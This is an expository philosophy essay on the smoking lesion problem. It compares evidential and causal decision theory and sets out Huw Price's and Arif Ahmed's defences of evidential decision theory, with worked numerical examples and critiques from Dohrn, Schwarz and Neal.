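# Huw Price and Arif Ahmed on the smoking lesion: two defences of evidential decision theory

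## The smoking lesion and the objection to evidential decision theory

The smoking lesion is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose when she is unsure what will happen. It is the standard counterexample to evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule of choosing the act with the best expected outcome, where the probability of each outcome is conditional on the act. Suppose that a lesion (a gene, in many versions) causes cancer and, by a separate route, makes people likely to smoke, and that smoking itself does not cause cancer. An agent who knows all this would mildly enjoy smoking, but she cares much more about avoiding cancer and does not know whether she has the lesion. Should she smoke?

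Most people answer yes. She either has the lesion or she doesn't, and nothing she does now will change that. But smokers carry the lesion far more often than abstainers do, so her smoking looks like evidence that she will get cancer, and EDT seems to tell her to give up a harmless pleasure. Huw Price and Arif Ahmed have each argued that EDT, correctly applied, recommends smoking.

The story goes back to an idea that tobacco companies promoted in the 1950s, when the high cancer rates among smokers became widely known. The idea was that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and the disease. Wolfgang Schwarz, who tells this history in his lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that the companies expected people who believed the idea to go on smoking. If the objection to EDT is right, EDT implies that those people should have quit anyway. The statistician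 R. A. Fisher took the genetic hypothesis seriously, and Brad Armendt's dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known counterexamples to theories like EDT. The hypothesis is false, but the thought experiment is only about what would be rational for someone who believed it.

### The two formulas

EDT and its rival, causal decision theory (CDT), both rank acts by expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and a credence is her degree of belief in something, expressed as a probability. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by her credences. The theories differ over which credences should do the weighting. For an act A and possible states of the world S, EDT uses

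EDT(A) = Σ Cr(S | A) × U(A & S)

where Cr(S | A) is the agent's credence in S conditional on A, that is, Cr(S & A) divided by Cr(A). The formula comes from Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

EDT uses conditional credences because the probability of an outcome can depend on which act is chosen. Schwarz's notes describe a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she will have had more fun if she didn't study, and that she therefore shouldn't study. She ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. If she is 90% confident of passing given that she studies and 20% confident given that she doesn't, studying has the higher expected utility (0.1 against −0.6 on the utilities Schwarz assigns). EDT correctly recommends studying without using the notion of a cause, which many of its defenders count as a virtue, since philosophers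 have never agreed on what causation is.

CDT is the rule to choose the act with the best expected effects, giving states the act cannot influence the same probability whatever one does. In the version due to David Lewis, the formula is

CDT(A) = Σ Cr(K) × U(A & K)

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend, causally, on what she does. The credence in K is unconditional, so it stays put as one moves from act to act. Other versions replace it with the probability of a conditional such as "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the versions make equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold, and the smoking lesion gives no reason to choose between them.

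The two formulas give the same result when acts and states are linked only because the act influences the state, as with studying and passing. They can give different results when an act is a sign of a state it does not influence.

### A population of 1,000

A fictional example illustrates the disagreement. Of 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion. The lesion leads to smoking by causing an urge to smoke, which 180 of the 200 carriers feel. Of the 800 people without the lesion, 80 feel the same urge for unrelated reasons. Among people with the urge, 90% smoke, and among people without it, 10% smoke. These two rates are the same for carriers and non-carriers. Cancer develops in 80% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers, whether or not they smoke.

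Of the 200 carriers, 164 smoke (162 of the 180 with the urge and 2 of the 20 without it). Of the other 800 people, 144 smoke (72 of the 80 with the urge and 72 of the 720 without it).

| | Smoke | Abstain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 164 | 36 | 200 |
| No lesion | 144 | 656 | 800 |
| Total | 308 | 692 | 1,000 |

So 164 of the 308 smokers carry the lesion (53%), but only 36 of the 692 abstainers do (5%). The cancer rate among smokers is 0.532 × 0.80 + 0.468 × 0.05, or about 44.9%. Among abstainers it is 0.052 × 0.80 + 0.948 × 0.05, or about 8.9%.

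Let smoking be worth +1 to the agent and cancer −100. Suppose she takes over the population's frequencies as her own credences. EDT then gives

EDT(smoke) = 0.449 × (−99) + 0.551 × 1 ≈ −43.9

EDT(abstain) = 0.089 × (−100) + 0.911 × 0 ≈ −8.9

and abstaining wins easily. For CDT the relevant fact is that smoking has no influence on whether she gets cancer. Her credence in cancer is therefore the overall rate, 200 cases in 1,000, for both acts:

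CDT(smoke) = 0.20 × (−99) + 0.80 × 1 = −19

CDT(abstain) = 0.20 × (−100) + 0.80 × 0 = −20

and smoking wins by exactly the value of the pleasure.

EDT's verdict against smoking doesn't depend much on the exact figures. With these utilities, EDT opposes smoking whenever the agent's credence in cancer given smoking exceeds her credence in cancer given abstaining by more than one percentage point. Here the gap is 36 points, so she would have to enjoy smoking more than 36 times as much for EDT to favour it. Schwarz uses a milder cancer (−10) and conditional credences of 0.8 and 0.2, which give −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. If there were no gap, EDT would favour smoking for the same reason that CDT does.

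The gap exists because the lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer, which makes them correlated although neither causes the other. If smoking and cancer were independent in this population, about 6% of people would both smoke and get cancer, but about 14% do. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out probabilistic conditions for a common cause in a posthumous book published in 1956, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* lists them. The cause must raise the probability of each effect. The lesion does this, since 82% of carriers smoke, compared with 18% of non-carriers, and 80% of carriers get cancer, compared with 5% of non-carriers. The correlation between the effects must also vanish once the cause is held fixed. It does here, because the cancer rate is 80% among carriers and 5% among non-carriers whether or not they smoke.

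Reichenbach's term for this is screening off. A screens off B from C if, once A is known, B gives no further evidence about C. The lesion screens off smoking from cancer:

Cr(cancer | lesion & smoke) = Cr(cancer | lesion) = 0.80

Smoking is bad news only because it is evidence of the lesion. A doctor who already knows from a scan whether her patient has the lesion therefore learns nothing more about his chance of getting cancer from hearing that he smokes.

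### Managing the news

Lewis gave the best-known statement of the complaint against EDT in *Causal decision theory* (Lewis 1988, first published in 1981). He granted that the noncausal theory is simple and elegant, but held that in cases of this kind it commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". The agent who abstains ensures that she won't receive bad news about herself, but does nothing about the condition the news concerns. Lewis also compared her to an ostrich for declining a good thing when doing so does not tend to prevent the evil.

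Allan Gibbard and William Harper drew the distinction behind the complaint in 1978. They separated an act's value as news, which conditional probabilities measure, from its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants. In the example, abstaining is much better news than smoking but slightly less effective at getting her what she wants, assuming that she cares about whether she has cancer and not about whether she has reason to think so.

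Suppose a technician has scanned the agent and knows the result. If the scan shows the lesion, smoking has an expected utility of −79 and abstaining −80. If it doesn't, the figures are −4 and −5. A technician who wished her well would therefore tell her to smoke in either case, and she can work this out without hearing from him. (Schwarz's notes contain a parallel argument about Newcomb's problem, with a friend who has seen inside the boxes.) Given either result, the probability of cancer no longer varies with the act, so EDT also recommends smoking. This is awkward for EDT because, if the agent's credences follow the population, it recommends abstaining while she is ignorant of the result and smoking as soon as she learns it, whichever result it is.

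An evidentialist can point out that abstainers fare better on average, but this is because few of them have the lesion. The agent can't gain this advantage by abstaining.

### Why the medical case carries more weight than the boxes

The smoking lesion has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, a more famous puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. On the usual reading, EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. CDT recommends taking both, because the contents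 are already settled and the two boxes together always hold a thousand dollars more than the opaque box alone.

Newcomb's problem, though, is persuasive as an argument against EDT mainly to people who would take both boxes anyway. An evidentialist can accept one-boxing, as many philosophers do. Nozick found that people "divide almost evenly" on the problem, with each half thinking the other silly. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

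Far fewer people agree with her if she accepts abstaining. The smoking lesion is a medical Newcomb case, a decision in which a bodily condition causes both an act and an illness, but the act does not cause the illness. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Ahmed's treatment of such cases, Schwarz writes that "almost everyone" thinks the advice to abstain is wrong. Daniel Dohrn, in *Egan and Agents*, thinks that medical cases permit a more confident verdict than Nozick's boxes, and he illustrates this with an example from Price. A state that precedes migraine makes people eat chocolate and later gives them the headache. Once a chocolate lover learns that the chocolate does not cause the headache, there is, as Price puts it, "no point in giving up chocolate". Medical cases are also harder to dismiss as science fiction, because they need no near-infallible predictor and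 epidemiologists routinely look for common causes of a habit and a disease.

### What an evidentialist can reply

Some evidentialists accept the advice. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* concludes that evidential reasoning seems to win in a medical Newcomb case, just as it does in Newcomb's problem. This position is consistent, and its defenders can point out that people who abstain fare better on average. But they must defend the judgement that the example was meant to expose as absurd, and must still explain why the advice should reverse after any scan.

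Another response is to change the theory. Dohrn proposes holding fixed the feature that the act is evidence for but cannot influence, and testing whether EDT's advice would then be misleading. Where it would, the agent should decide with "fictive" conditional credences that are equal for all her acts. In the example, she would use the same probability of the lesion for smoking and for abstaining, and smoking would have an expected utility 1 higher whatever that probability was. The repair works, but Dohrn acknowledges that the test brings in an aspect of CDT, because the agent has to know which features are causally independent of her choice. An evidentialist who wanted to keep causation out of the theory of rational choice would therefore be giving up much of what she was defending.

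The remaining reply keeps EDT's formula but disputes the numbers put into it. The formula uses the agent's credences, but the figure of −43.9 came from using population frequencies for them, and that step needs an argument. The frequencies are the right guide for someone who draws one of the 1,000 people at random and learns only that this person smokes. The agent, however, is deciding whether to smoke herself, and she may know things about herself that the survey leaves out. If her credence in the lesion is the same given smoking as given abstaining, the 36-point gap disappears and EDT recommends smoking. Huttegger recounts in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Jeffrey and the philosopher Ellery Eells had both looked for a reconciliation along these lines by the early 1980s.

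Anyone who gives this reply must show that the agent's credences differ from the frequencies, without assuming that her act doesn't cause the lesion. An evidentialist who treats smoking as no evidence of the lesion because it doesn't cause the lesion has in effect adopted CDT.

Price and Ahmed both reply in this way, for different reasons. Price argues that an act one chooses for reasons is no longer the symptom that the statistics describe. He made this argument in "Against Causal Decision Theory" (1986) and developed it in papers on agency and causation in 1991 and 1992. Ahmed uses the tickle defence, which relies on the agent's knowledge of her own urge. He gives it in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a book-length case for EDT. In the book he also endorses taking one box in Newcomb's problem, as Weirich (2015) notes in a review, whereas Price's 1986 argument favours taking two.

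## Price: deciding for a reason changes what the act shows

Price's argument starts from the premise that every deliberating agent knows what her reason would be for whatever she ends up doing. He first gave the argument in *Against causal decision theory* (1986) and restated it in "Agency and Probabilistic Causality" (1991), using the case of the chocolate lover with migraines. The steps below follow Dohrn's *Egan and Agents*, which gives page references to both papers.

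Dohrn calls the chocolate lover Coco. Coco knows that a premigrainous state causes both the eating and the headache, but he doesn't know whether he is in that state.

1. Coco enjoys chocolate, and it does him no harm. EDT could therefore favour abstaining only because abstaining is good news, a sign that he is not in the premigrainous state.
2. If Coco follows EDT and abstains, he abstains in order to avoid bad news.
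3. This motive supplies what Price calls "an alternative causal explanation of his decision to decline", and the explanation does not mention the premigrainous state. Coco turns the chocolate down because of a piece of reasoning, not because he lacks the craving.
4. The principle of total evidence, in Price's wording, is "in making a probabilistic judgement, take into account all the relevant evidence available". Coco's motive is relevant, and he knows what it is. So he needs Cr(premigrainous state | abstain in order to avoid the news), not Cr(premigrainous state | abstain).
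5. The frequency of the state among ordinary abstainers doesn't give him this number, because many of them abstain simply because they don't fancy chocolate. He has no other source for it.
6. Since he can't make the comparison, he sets the correlation aside, as he would any other unknown feature of his situation. He still knows that he will enjoy the chocolate if he eats it and won't if he abstains, whatever his reasons. So he should eat it.

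Price's argument needs only the premise that Coco doesn't know how common the premigrainous state is among people who abstain for Coco's reason. He can therefore accept that abstaining for that reason is some evidence of not being in the state. Perhaps people in the state find such a resolution harder to keep, in which case those who keep it would still be in the state less often than those who give in. The last step of the argument is weaker, because people who lack the exact statistic they need usually estimate it from the nearest one they have. A doctor with no trial data on patients over ninety, for example, still uses what she knows about patients of eighty.

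A critic might also stipulate that eating chocolate is correlated with the premigrainous state whatever Coco's reasons for eating it. In the 1991 paper, Price denies that Coco has to accept this. To make a decision at all, Coco must assume that whether he eats is up to him and that his choice will depend on his beliefs and desires in the usual way.

### The wrong comparison group

In the population of 1,000, EDT's case for abstaining rested on the low rate of the lesion among the 692 abstainers, about 5%. But 666 of them never had the urge to smoke, and only 18 of those (2.7%) carry the lesion, which lowers the rate for the whole group. The agent in the thought experiment would abstain only because she had thought about the statistics, so the 666 are the wrong people to compare her with. The other 26 abstainers did have the urge, but the figures don't show what stopped them. Some may have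 had asthma or no money, and perhaps none of them was trying to avoid bad news about a lesion. The expected utility of −8.9 for abstaining therefore depends on a frequency that doesn't apply to her.

Knowing that she had the urge would also take her out of the group of 666, which is how the tickle defence works. Price doesn't need her to notice an urge, because she would know that she had only one reason to abstain even if the lesion worked entirely below awareness. His argument therefore applies even to agents with poor insight into their own feelings, but it leaves them with an unknown probability, whereas the tickle defence is meant to give them equal probabilities.

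*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) gives Price some support. It represents the smoking lesion as a set of equations, each specifying what determines one variable. If a person follows EDT or CDT, her theory and her beliefs about the world together determine whether she smokes, so a lesion that affects neither makes no difference to what she does. Such a lesion can influence smoking in this model only if some people follow neither theory, and the correlation then comes from those people, who don't decide as she does. Sjölander notes that the model can also include a lesion that alters people's beliefs or their choice of decision theory. The argument would not hold for that kind of lesion.

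### Agent probabilities

An unknown probability is awkward for a theory that multiplies probabilities by utilities. Peter Menzies and Price offered something more definite in "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993). An agent probability is the probability an agent assigns to an outcome given an act, supposing that the act comes about "ab initio, as a free act of the agent concerned". She imagines that the act's history begins with her own free choice. The act's usual causes play no part in that history, so the act is no longer evidence of them, but its consequences are unaffected.

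In *The practical arrow*, Price uses Damiel, an angel in Wim Wenders' film *Wings of Desire*, to illustrate how an agent's probabilities differ from an observer's. Suppose that people who grew up in Berlin tend to choose a particular kind of doughnut. Damiel, who doesn't know whether the woman he loves grew up there, can sensibly hope that she will choose that kind, because it would be a sign that she did. But it would make no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up in Berlin, even if she had forgotten where she grew up. Choosing it for that reason would undermine the usual correlation between the choice and growing up in Berlin.

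The would-be smoker is in the woman's position. If she supposes that she smokes as a free act with a fresh history, her smoking tells her nothing about the lesion, and the same goes for abstaining. Her agent probability of cancer is therefore the same number, p, for both acts. With smoking worth +1 and cancer −100, EDT gives

EDT(smoke) = p × (−99) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 100p

EDT(abstain) = p × (−100) + (1 − p) × 0 = −100p

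Smoking is better by exactly 1, whatever p is. This improves on the 1986 argument, which required her to ignore a correlation because she had no figure for it. Here she can be quite unsure how likely cancer is, as long as she is sure that the probability is the same whether or not she smokes.

Menzies and Price then explain causation in terms of agent probabilities. For one event, A, to cause another, B, is for A to be something that a free agent could effectively use to get B. A is effective in this sense if the agent probability of B is higher given A than given not-A. By this test smoking does not cause cancer, but the lesion does, since anyone who could give people the lesion would make cancer more likely. Price applies the same test to the doughnuts in *The practical arrow*. If parents choose to raise a child in Berlin, the craving reliably follows later in life. If an experimenter induces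 the craving in an adult, there is no guarantee that the adult grew up in Berlin. So the childhood causes the craving, and not the other way round.

Critics have found this account hard to apply to particular events. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's passes through the falling glass. Throwing a stone at a bottle is generally an effective means of breaking it, so a rule about kinds of event counts both throws as causes, although only Suzy's was. A rule about the single throw also fails, because Billy was about to throw too, so Suzy's throw hardly raised the probability that the bottle would break. This is a problem for the definition of causation, but the smoker can decide using only the agent probabilities.

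### Are these causal probabilities under another name?

A causal decision theorist will say that Price has adopted CDT. In Sjölander's framework, CDT evaluates smoking by deleting the equation that normally determines whether a person smokes and setting the value by hand, which statisticians call an intervention. This leaves the lesion and everything else that comes before the act unchanged, as a fresh history does. If p is the overall cancer rate of 20%, the two acts get −19 and −20, as they do under CDT. Menzies, the co-inventor of agent probabilities, still thought that a causal decision theory was needed. The dissertation *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* argues against any defence of Jeffrey's theory that tries to reconcile it with causal decision theories.

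Price's best reply depends on a question he and Liu ask: does a causal connection between A and B make it rational to do A to achieve B, or does the rationality of doing so ground the fact that A causes B? CDT seems to presuppose the first answer, while Price's account of causation requires the second. If he is right, agent probabilities agree with causal ones because causal judgements come from the agent's point of view. He acknowledges the resemblance to interventions. In *The practical arrow*, Price describes the interventionist approach of James Woodward and Judea Pearl as what one gets by idealising the agent, and argues that it cannot explain why causes come before their effects unless it keeps its link to real agents.

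Papineau, in *Can We Reduce Causal Direction to Probabilities?*, explains things in the opposite order. He starts from the fork asymmetry, roughly the fact that correlated events tend to have a common cause that screens them off from each other, but no common effect that does so. He uses this asymmetry to analyse the direction of causation, and then uses the direction of causation to explain agency. If Papineau is right, causal direction doesn't depend on the agent's point of view, and Price's version of EDT looks much more like CDT. The smoking lesion can't settle this dispute, because both sides recommend smoking.

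Even if Price is right about the order of explanation, his defence has a gap. EDT's formula uses the agent's credences given that she smokes. An agent probability is the credence she would have if her smoking had no causes earlier than her deliberation, but she may well believe that it has such causes, like everybody else's choices. Price therefore has to hold that when a person deliberates, her credences about her own options are agent probabilities. The principle of total evidence partly supports this, since her reasons are part of her evidence, but it doesn't require her to suppose that her reasons have no causes of their own.

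Sjölander's further point, that it makes little sense to distinguish causal from evidential utility for a single agent, doesn't close this gap. What happens to a particular person if she smokes is the same whether she chooses to smoke or somebody makes her. But the two expectations are guaranteed to coincide only if they are correct and based on all the facts about her, including whether she has the lesion. The smoker doesn't know whether she has it, and the theories disagree only about people who lack that knowledge.

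In the same paper, Sjölander also shows that a population would do at least as well on average if everyone followed CDT as if everyone followed EDT. The result assumes that everyone has accurate beliefs about the averages their theory uses, and that following a theory affects people's welfare only through their acts. But Sjölander defines EDT as maximising the average utility of those in the population who perform the act. Price's agent rejects this average as not her own, so the result doesn't count against his version of EDT.

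### Circularity and the comparison with colour

"Bringing about" and "free act" already sound like causal notions, so a definition of causation that uses them seems circular. Menzies and Price answer by comparison with colour. One might say that a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. The word "red" appears on both sides, but the account is still informative, because a child can learn from tomatoes and fire engines what it is for something to look red, without first having a theory of redness. In the same way, people have direct experience, from infancy, of doing one thing and thereby getting another, and can learn from it what it is to bring something about. The philosopher Michael Dummett held a similar view in a 1964 article that Price quotes. He thought that people could arrive at causal beliefs only by starting with those in which the cause is their own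 voluntary action. But he also thought that "intelligent trees", which observe but never act, could have some concept of cause.

This reply explains how someone could acquire the concept, but the smoker also has to know which correlations her free choice breaks. It breaks the correlation between smoking and the lesion, but not the one between smoking and stained fingers. If she sorts them by asking which are effects of smoking, she is using CDT's distinction to work out EDT's probabilities. Price sorts them by time. Deliberation happens before the act, so it disrupts the act's usual connections with earlier events and leaves its connections with later ones. Price finds the idea in a 1929 paper by Frank Ramsey, who wrote that an agent's present volition is, for her, irrelevant to any past event, though to another person it can serve as a sign of the past. The lesion was there before the choice,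 so the criterion gives the right answer about smoking without using the word "cause".

### Dohrn's objection and the psychopath button

Dohrn grants that someone who abstains to avoid the news belongs to a special group of abstainers, but objects that this makes only one of the two probabilities unknown. If Coco eats the chocolate, he eats it because he enjoys it, and the premigrainous state may be what makes it enjoyable. The state can work through his tastes without bypassing his reasoning, so that he chooses freely, based on his own desires, and his eating is still a sign of the state.

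In the population of 1,000, suppose the smoker keeps the frequencies for smoking, which give smoking an expected utility of −43.9, and rejects only the frequency for abstaining. Smoking then has the higher expected utility only if her credence in cancer, given that she abstains to avoid the news, is above 43.9%. If abstaining for that reason gave her no evidence about the lesion, that credence would be 20%, and abstaining would have the higher expected utility, at −20. So Price doesn't get the verdict he wants if the evidential link is broken only for abstaining.

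Price could reply that the agent's liking for chocolate or cigarettes exists before she chooses, so it is the same evidence about her condition whether she indulges or abstains. This seems right, but it depends on the agent knowing her own desires, which brings Price close to the tickle defence. His other option is to rely on agent probabilities, which treat either act as if its history began with her choice.

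The second option has trouble with a case that Andy Egan published in 2007 as a counterexample to CDT. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he would much rather live with psychopaths than die. He is quite confident that he isn't one, and also that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan concludes that it would be irrational to press, and Dohrn reports that informal polls of philosophers untrained in decision theory strongly support him. CDT recommends pressing because it uses Paul's present low credence that he is a psychopath. Agent probabilities also favour pressing, since a free act with a fresh history is no evidence of psychopathy. Dohrn thinks the 1986 argument does no better. Paul doesn't know how likely he is to be a psychopath given that he refrains in order to avoid the news that he is one. If he therefore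 ignores the whole correlation, as Coco did, he has as much reason to press as Coco has to eat.

Dohrn points out that Coco can't avoid a migraine by abstaining, whereas Paul can avoid death by not pressing, whatever his reasons. This difference is hard for a defender of Price to use, because Paul also needs to know how dangerous pressing is, and he can see the danger only if he treats pressing as evidence about himself.

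Dohrn's repair uses the same "fictive" credences for every act, by default the average of the original conditional credences. Suppose Coco's credence that he is in the premigrainous state is 0.9 if he eats and 0.2 if he abstains, that the state always leads to migraine, and that a migraine is worth −100 and the chocolate +1. His fictive credence is then 0.55 for both acts. For Paul, Dohrn sets the credence that he is a psychopath at 0.9 if he presses and 0.2 if he refrains. Being a psychopath is worth −10, being killed −100, and surviving in a world without psychopaths +20.

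| Credences used | Coco eats | Coco abstains | Paul presses | Paul refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.2) | −89 | −20 | −97 | −2 |
| Average (0.55 for both acts) | −54 | −55 | −51.5 | −5.5 |
| Cautious (0.9 for both acts) | −89 | −90 | −97 | −9 |

The repair gives the intuitive answer in both cases, and Dohrn argues that it works even if Price is right about Coco's reasons. But the answer is less secure for Paul than for Coco. Any shared credence makes eating better by 1 for Coco, whereas on Paul's values pressing is better whenever the shared credence is below one in six. Dohrn sets Paul's initial credence that he is a psychopath at 0.25, which is too high to produce Egan's problem, because CDT would then also recommend refraining (−12.5 for pressing against −2.5). With an initial credence of 0.1, CDT would favour pressing (7 against −1), and so would the repaired EDT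 if Paul used 0.1 for both acts. Requiring equal credences is therefore enough to let Coco eat his chocolate, but Paul refrains only if he also averages his conditional credences, or leans towards the higher one out of caution.

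## Ahmed: what a self-aware agent learns from her own choice

Arif Ahmed's defence rests on what a person facing the smoking lesion already knows about herself before she chooses. It appears in chapter 4 of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, where he looks for realistic cases in which EDT gives obviously bad advice. In the preface, he calls causality "a pointless superstition" but says he will argue only for the "pointless" part, the claim that beliefs about causes play no special role in decisions. If EDT gave silly advice in an everyday medical case, and correcting it required beliefs about causes, that claim would be false.

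### The tickle defence

The defence comes from Eells, who published *Rational Decision and Causality* in 1982. Its name comes from a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem, described in Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023). An agent feels a tickle in his little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the opaque box. He can therefore tell from the tickle whether the money is there, and his choice gives him no further evidence. Real agents may have no such tickle, but Eells thought that knowing their own beliefs and desires would have the same effect.

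Ahmed's version has two premises. The first, which he calls mental causation, is that the lesion causes smoking only through the beliefs and desires the agent has before she decides. The second, which he calls transparency, is that she knows those beliefs and desires well enough that she learns nothing more about them from her choice. If both are true, her smoking is not evidence that she has the lesion.

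Khan sets out Eells's reasoning in probabilities. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Since the lesion affects smoking only through T,

Cr(smoke | T & lesion) = Cr(smoke | T & no lesion)

An agent who is certain of T can drop it from both sides:

Cr(smoke | lesion) = Cr(smoke | no lesion)

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so

Cr(lesion | smoke) = Cr(lesion | abstain)

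and cancer is therefore equally likely whichever she does. Mental causation is a claim about causes, but it serves only to explain why she has these credences. EDT's formula uses the credences alone.

In the population of 1,000, the urge to smoke plays the part of the tickle. Dividing people by whether they feel it gives these figures:

| | Carriers among smokers | Carriers among abstainers | Cancer rate | EDT(smoke) | EDT(abstain) |
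|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urge (260 people) | 162 of 234 (69.2%) | 18 of 26 (69.2%) | 56.9% | −55.9 | −56.9 |
| No urge (740 people) | 2 of 74 (2.7%) | 18 of 666 (2.7%) | 7.0% | −6.0 | −7.0 |

Smoking is better by 1 in both rows, assuming that people without the urge would still mildly enjoy it. The 36-point gap in cancer rates between smokers and abstainers arose because 234 of the 308 smokers had the urge, compared with 26 of the 692 abstainers. Noticing the urge is very bad news for the agent, but she gets that news before she chooses, and abstaining won't change it.

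She does have to be very sure of what she feels. Suppose cancer is 100 times as bad for her as smoking is pleasant, she is only 99% confident that she has the urge, and she would smoke with probability 90% if she had it and 10% if she didn't. Abstaining would then raise her credence that she lacks the urge from 1% to about 8%. Cancer would be about four percentage points more likely given smoking than given abstaining, so EDT would recommend abstaining. She must be about 99.8% confident that she has the urge before EDT recommends smoking. If she enjoyed smoking more, the threshold would be lower.

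In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) calls the defence "perhaps too clever" and doubts that it explains why nearly everyone thinks the agent should smoke. He suggests that people may be applying CDT intuitively, with the tickle added afterwards to avoid appealing to causation. He may well be right about the psychology, but Ahmed is defending EDT's advice, so he only needs to show that EDT recommends smoking, not explain why people agree.

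### Could the lesion bypass desire?

Ahmed supports mental causation by pointing to familiar cases where a bodily state affects what a person wants. Smoking, for example, is thought to strengthen the desire to smoke by acting on the brain's reward pathway. A lesion that moved someone's hand to the packet regardless of her wishes would be much stranger and would leave her with little to decide.

Bas van Fraassen suggested a subtler variant, which Schwarz discusses in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, where the lesion affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. For example, non-carriers who intend to smoke might tend to get distracted before they find a lighter. Smoking would then be evidence of the lesion even for someone who knew her own desires perfectly. Ahmed answers that this person can't really choose between smoking and not smoking. She can only choose whether to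 try, and trying isn't evidence of the lesion.

For example, suppose trying to smoke succeeds for 90% of carriers but only 30% of non-carriers, and the agent's credence that she has the lesion is 20%. Learning that she had smoked would raise that credence to 43%, but learning that she had tried would leave it at 20%. Trying gives her a 42% chance of the pleasure, so EDT values trying at −19.6 and not trying at −20. Schwarz thinks Ahmed's answer is right.

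A lesion might also lead people to smoke by making them more likely to use CDT as their decision rule. Nozick discussed a possibility of this kind in 1969, but Ahmed calls it absurd for a realistic lesion. He argues that a realistic lesion would make people smoke more whether or not they had heard of the correlation with cancer. EDT and CDT give the same advice to people who haven't heard of it, so a lesion that only favoured one rule over the other wouldn't change how much they smoked. Eells rejected the possibility because he thought a rational agent would expect the causes of her rationality, such as her training, to overwhelm any influence the lesion had on her choice of rule.

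Neal disputes both arguments. In reply to Ahmed, he describes a society in which everyone wants to smoke but wants much more to avoid cancer. People once believed, wrongly, that smoking was correlated with cancer without causing it. Some smoked anyway and others refrained. Later research found that such a correlation had since appeared, and a randomized trial confirmed that smoking was harmless. Interviews found no difference between smokers and abstainers in their beliefs or desires. Nobody in this society is ignorant of the correlation, so Ahmed's argument applies to no one in it, and the only explanation left is that carriers tend to use a different decision rule. Neal also points out that Eells's argument requires everyone to have settled on the correct decision theory, when decades of debate about Newcomb's problem show that thoughtful people persist in mistakes about it.

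Neal thinks that in this society EDT recommends abstaining, but the agent should smoke anyway. He compares her to someone who notices that the people she considers rational get cancer more often than those she considers irrational. That person would hardly try to avoid cancer by doing something she considered irrational.

An evidentialist could treat the decision rule as one more tickle. An agent who knows that she follows EDT already has whatever evidence her rule provides, so she would learn nothing more from smoking, and EDT would recommend it. But then followers of EDT would smoke just as followers of CDT do, and the correlation in Neal's story would disappear. The story therefore works best if people don't know which rule they use, and Neal allows that they may use it unconsciously. He admits that the story is "rather implausible", though not much more so than the usual version. It is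 a coherent exception to mental causation, but it poses little threat to a claim about realistic cases.

Neal also finds it odd that Ahmed accepts a similar route in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two people each do better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ahmed thinks a common cause might shape their deliberation, so that each one's choice is evidence of the other's. Ahmed can probably hold both views, because his argument against the lesion depends on its effect on people who have never heard of the correlation, whereas the prisoners need to reason alike only about the dilemma they face.

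### Does the agent know what she wants?

Transparency is the more vulnerable premise. Ahmed, citing Paul Horwich, suggests that someone without full information about her own credences and utilities couldn't apply the rules of decision theory. Schwarz calls this "just confused". According to decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility given the beliefs and desires she actually has. She can do that without knowing what they are, much as people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Earlier in the book, Ahmed invited readers to think of beliefs and desires as a complicated amalgam of preferences, recoverable from those preferences by a mathematical theorem. The theorem's axioms don't imply that the agent knows her beliefs and desires. Such ignorance isn't unrealistic either, since according to many popular psychological theories, people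 act on desires they don't know about.

Ahmed's second defence is that deliberation would supply the missing knowledge. As the agent decides to smoke, she becomes confident that she will, and this might reveal her desire to her before she acts. Schwarz replies that what she learns this way comes too late or does too little. Once she is certain that she will smoke, smoking gives her no new evidence, but she has also finished deciding. Her credence in cancer given that she abstains is then undefined, because its formula divides by her credence that she will abstain, which is zero.

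Smoking is still bad news for an agent who is confident, but not certain, that she will smoke. Suppose an agent in the population of 1,000 doesn't know whether she has the urge and becomes 95% confident that she will smoke. Her overall credence in the lesion rises from 20% to about 51%. But if nothing else changes, her credence in the lesion is still 53% given smoking and 5% given abstaining, and the EDT values are still −43.9 for smoking and −8.9 for abstaining.

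Deliberation would have to change those conditional credences as well. Simon Huttegger has built a model in which it does, drawing on Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation as a gradual process. At each moment, the agent's probability of choosing an act rises or falls in proportion to its advantage in expected utility, and she takes the shift into account when she evaluates the acts again. In Huttegger's model, she also comes to know her own beliefs and desires as she deliberates, which weakens the evidential link between act and state. Khan shows that in problems structured like Newcomb's, the agent always ends up choosing the dominant act, which here would be smoking, no matter how the link weakens. But in Death in Damascus, where a traveller must choose between two cities and Death has reliably predicted where she will be, the outcome can depend on how the link weakens.

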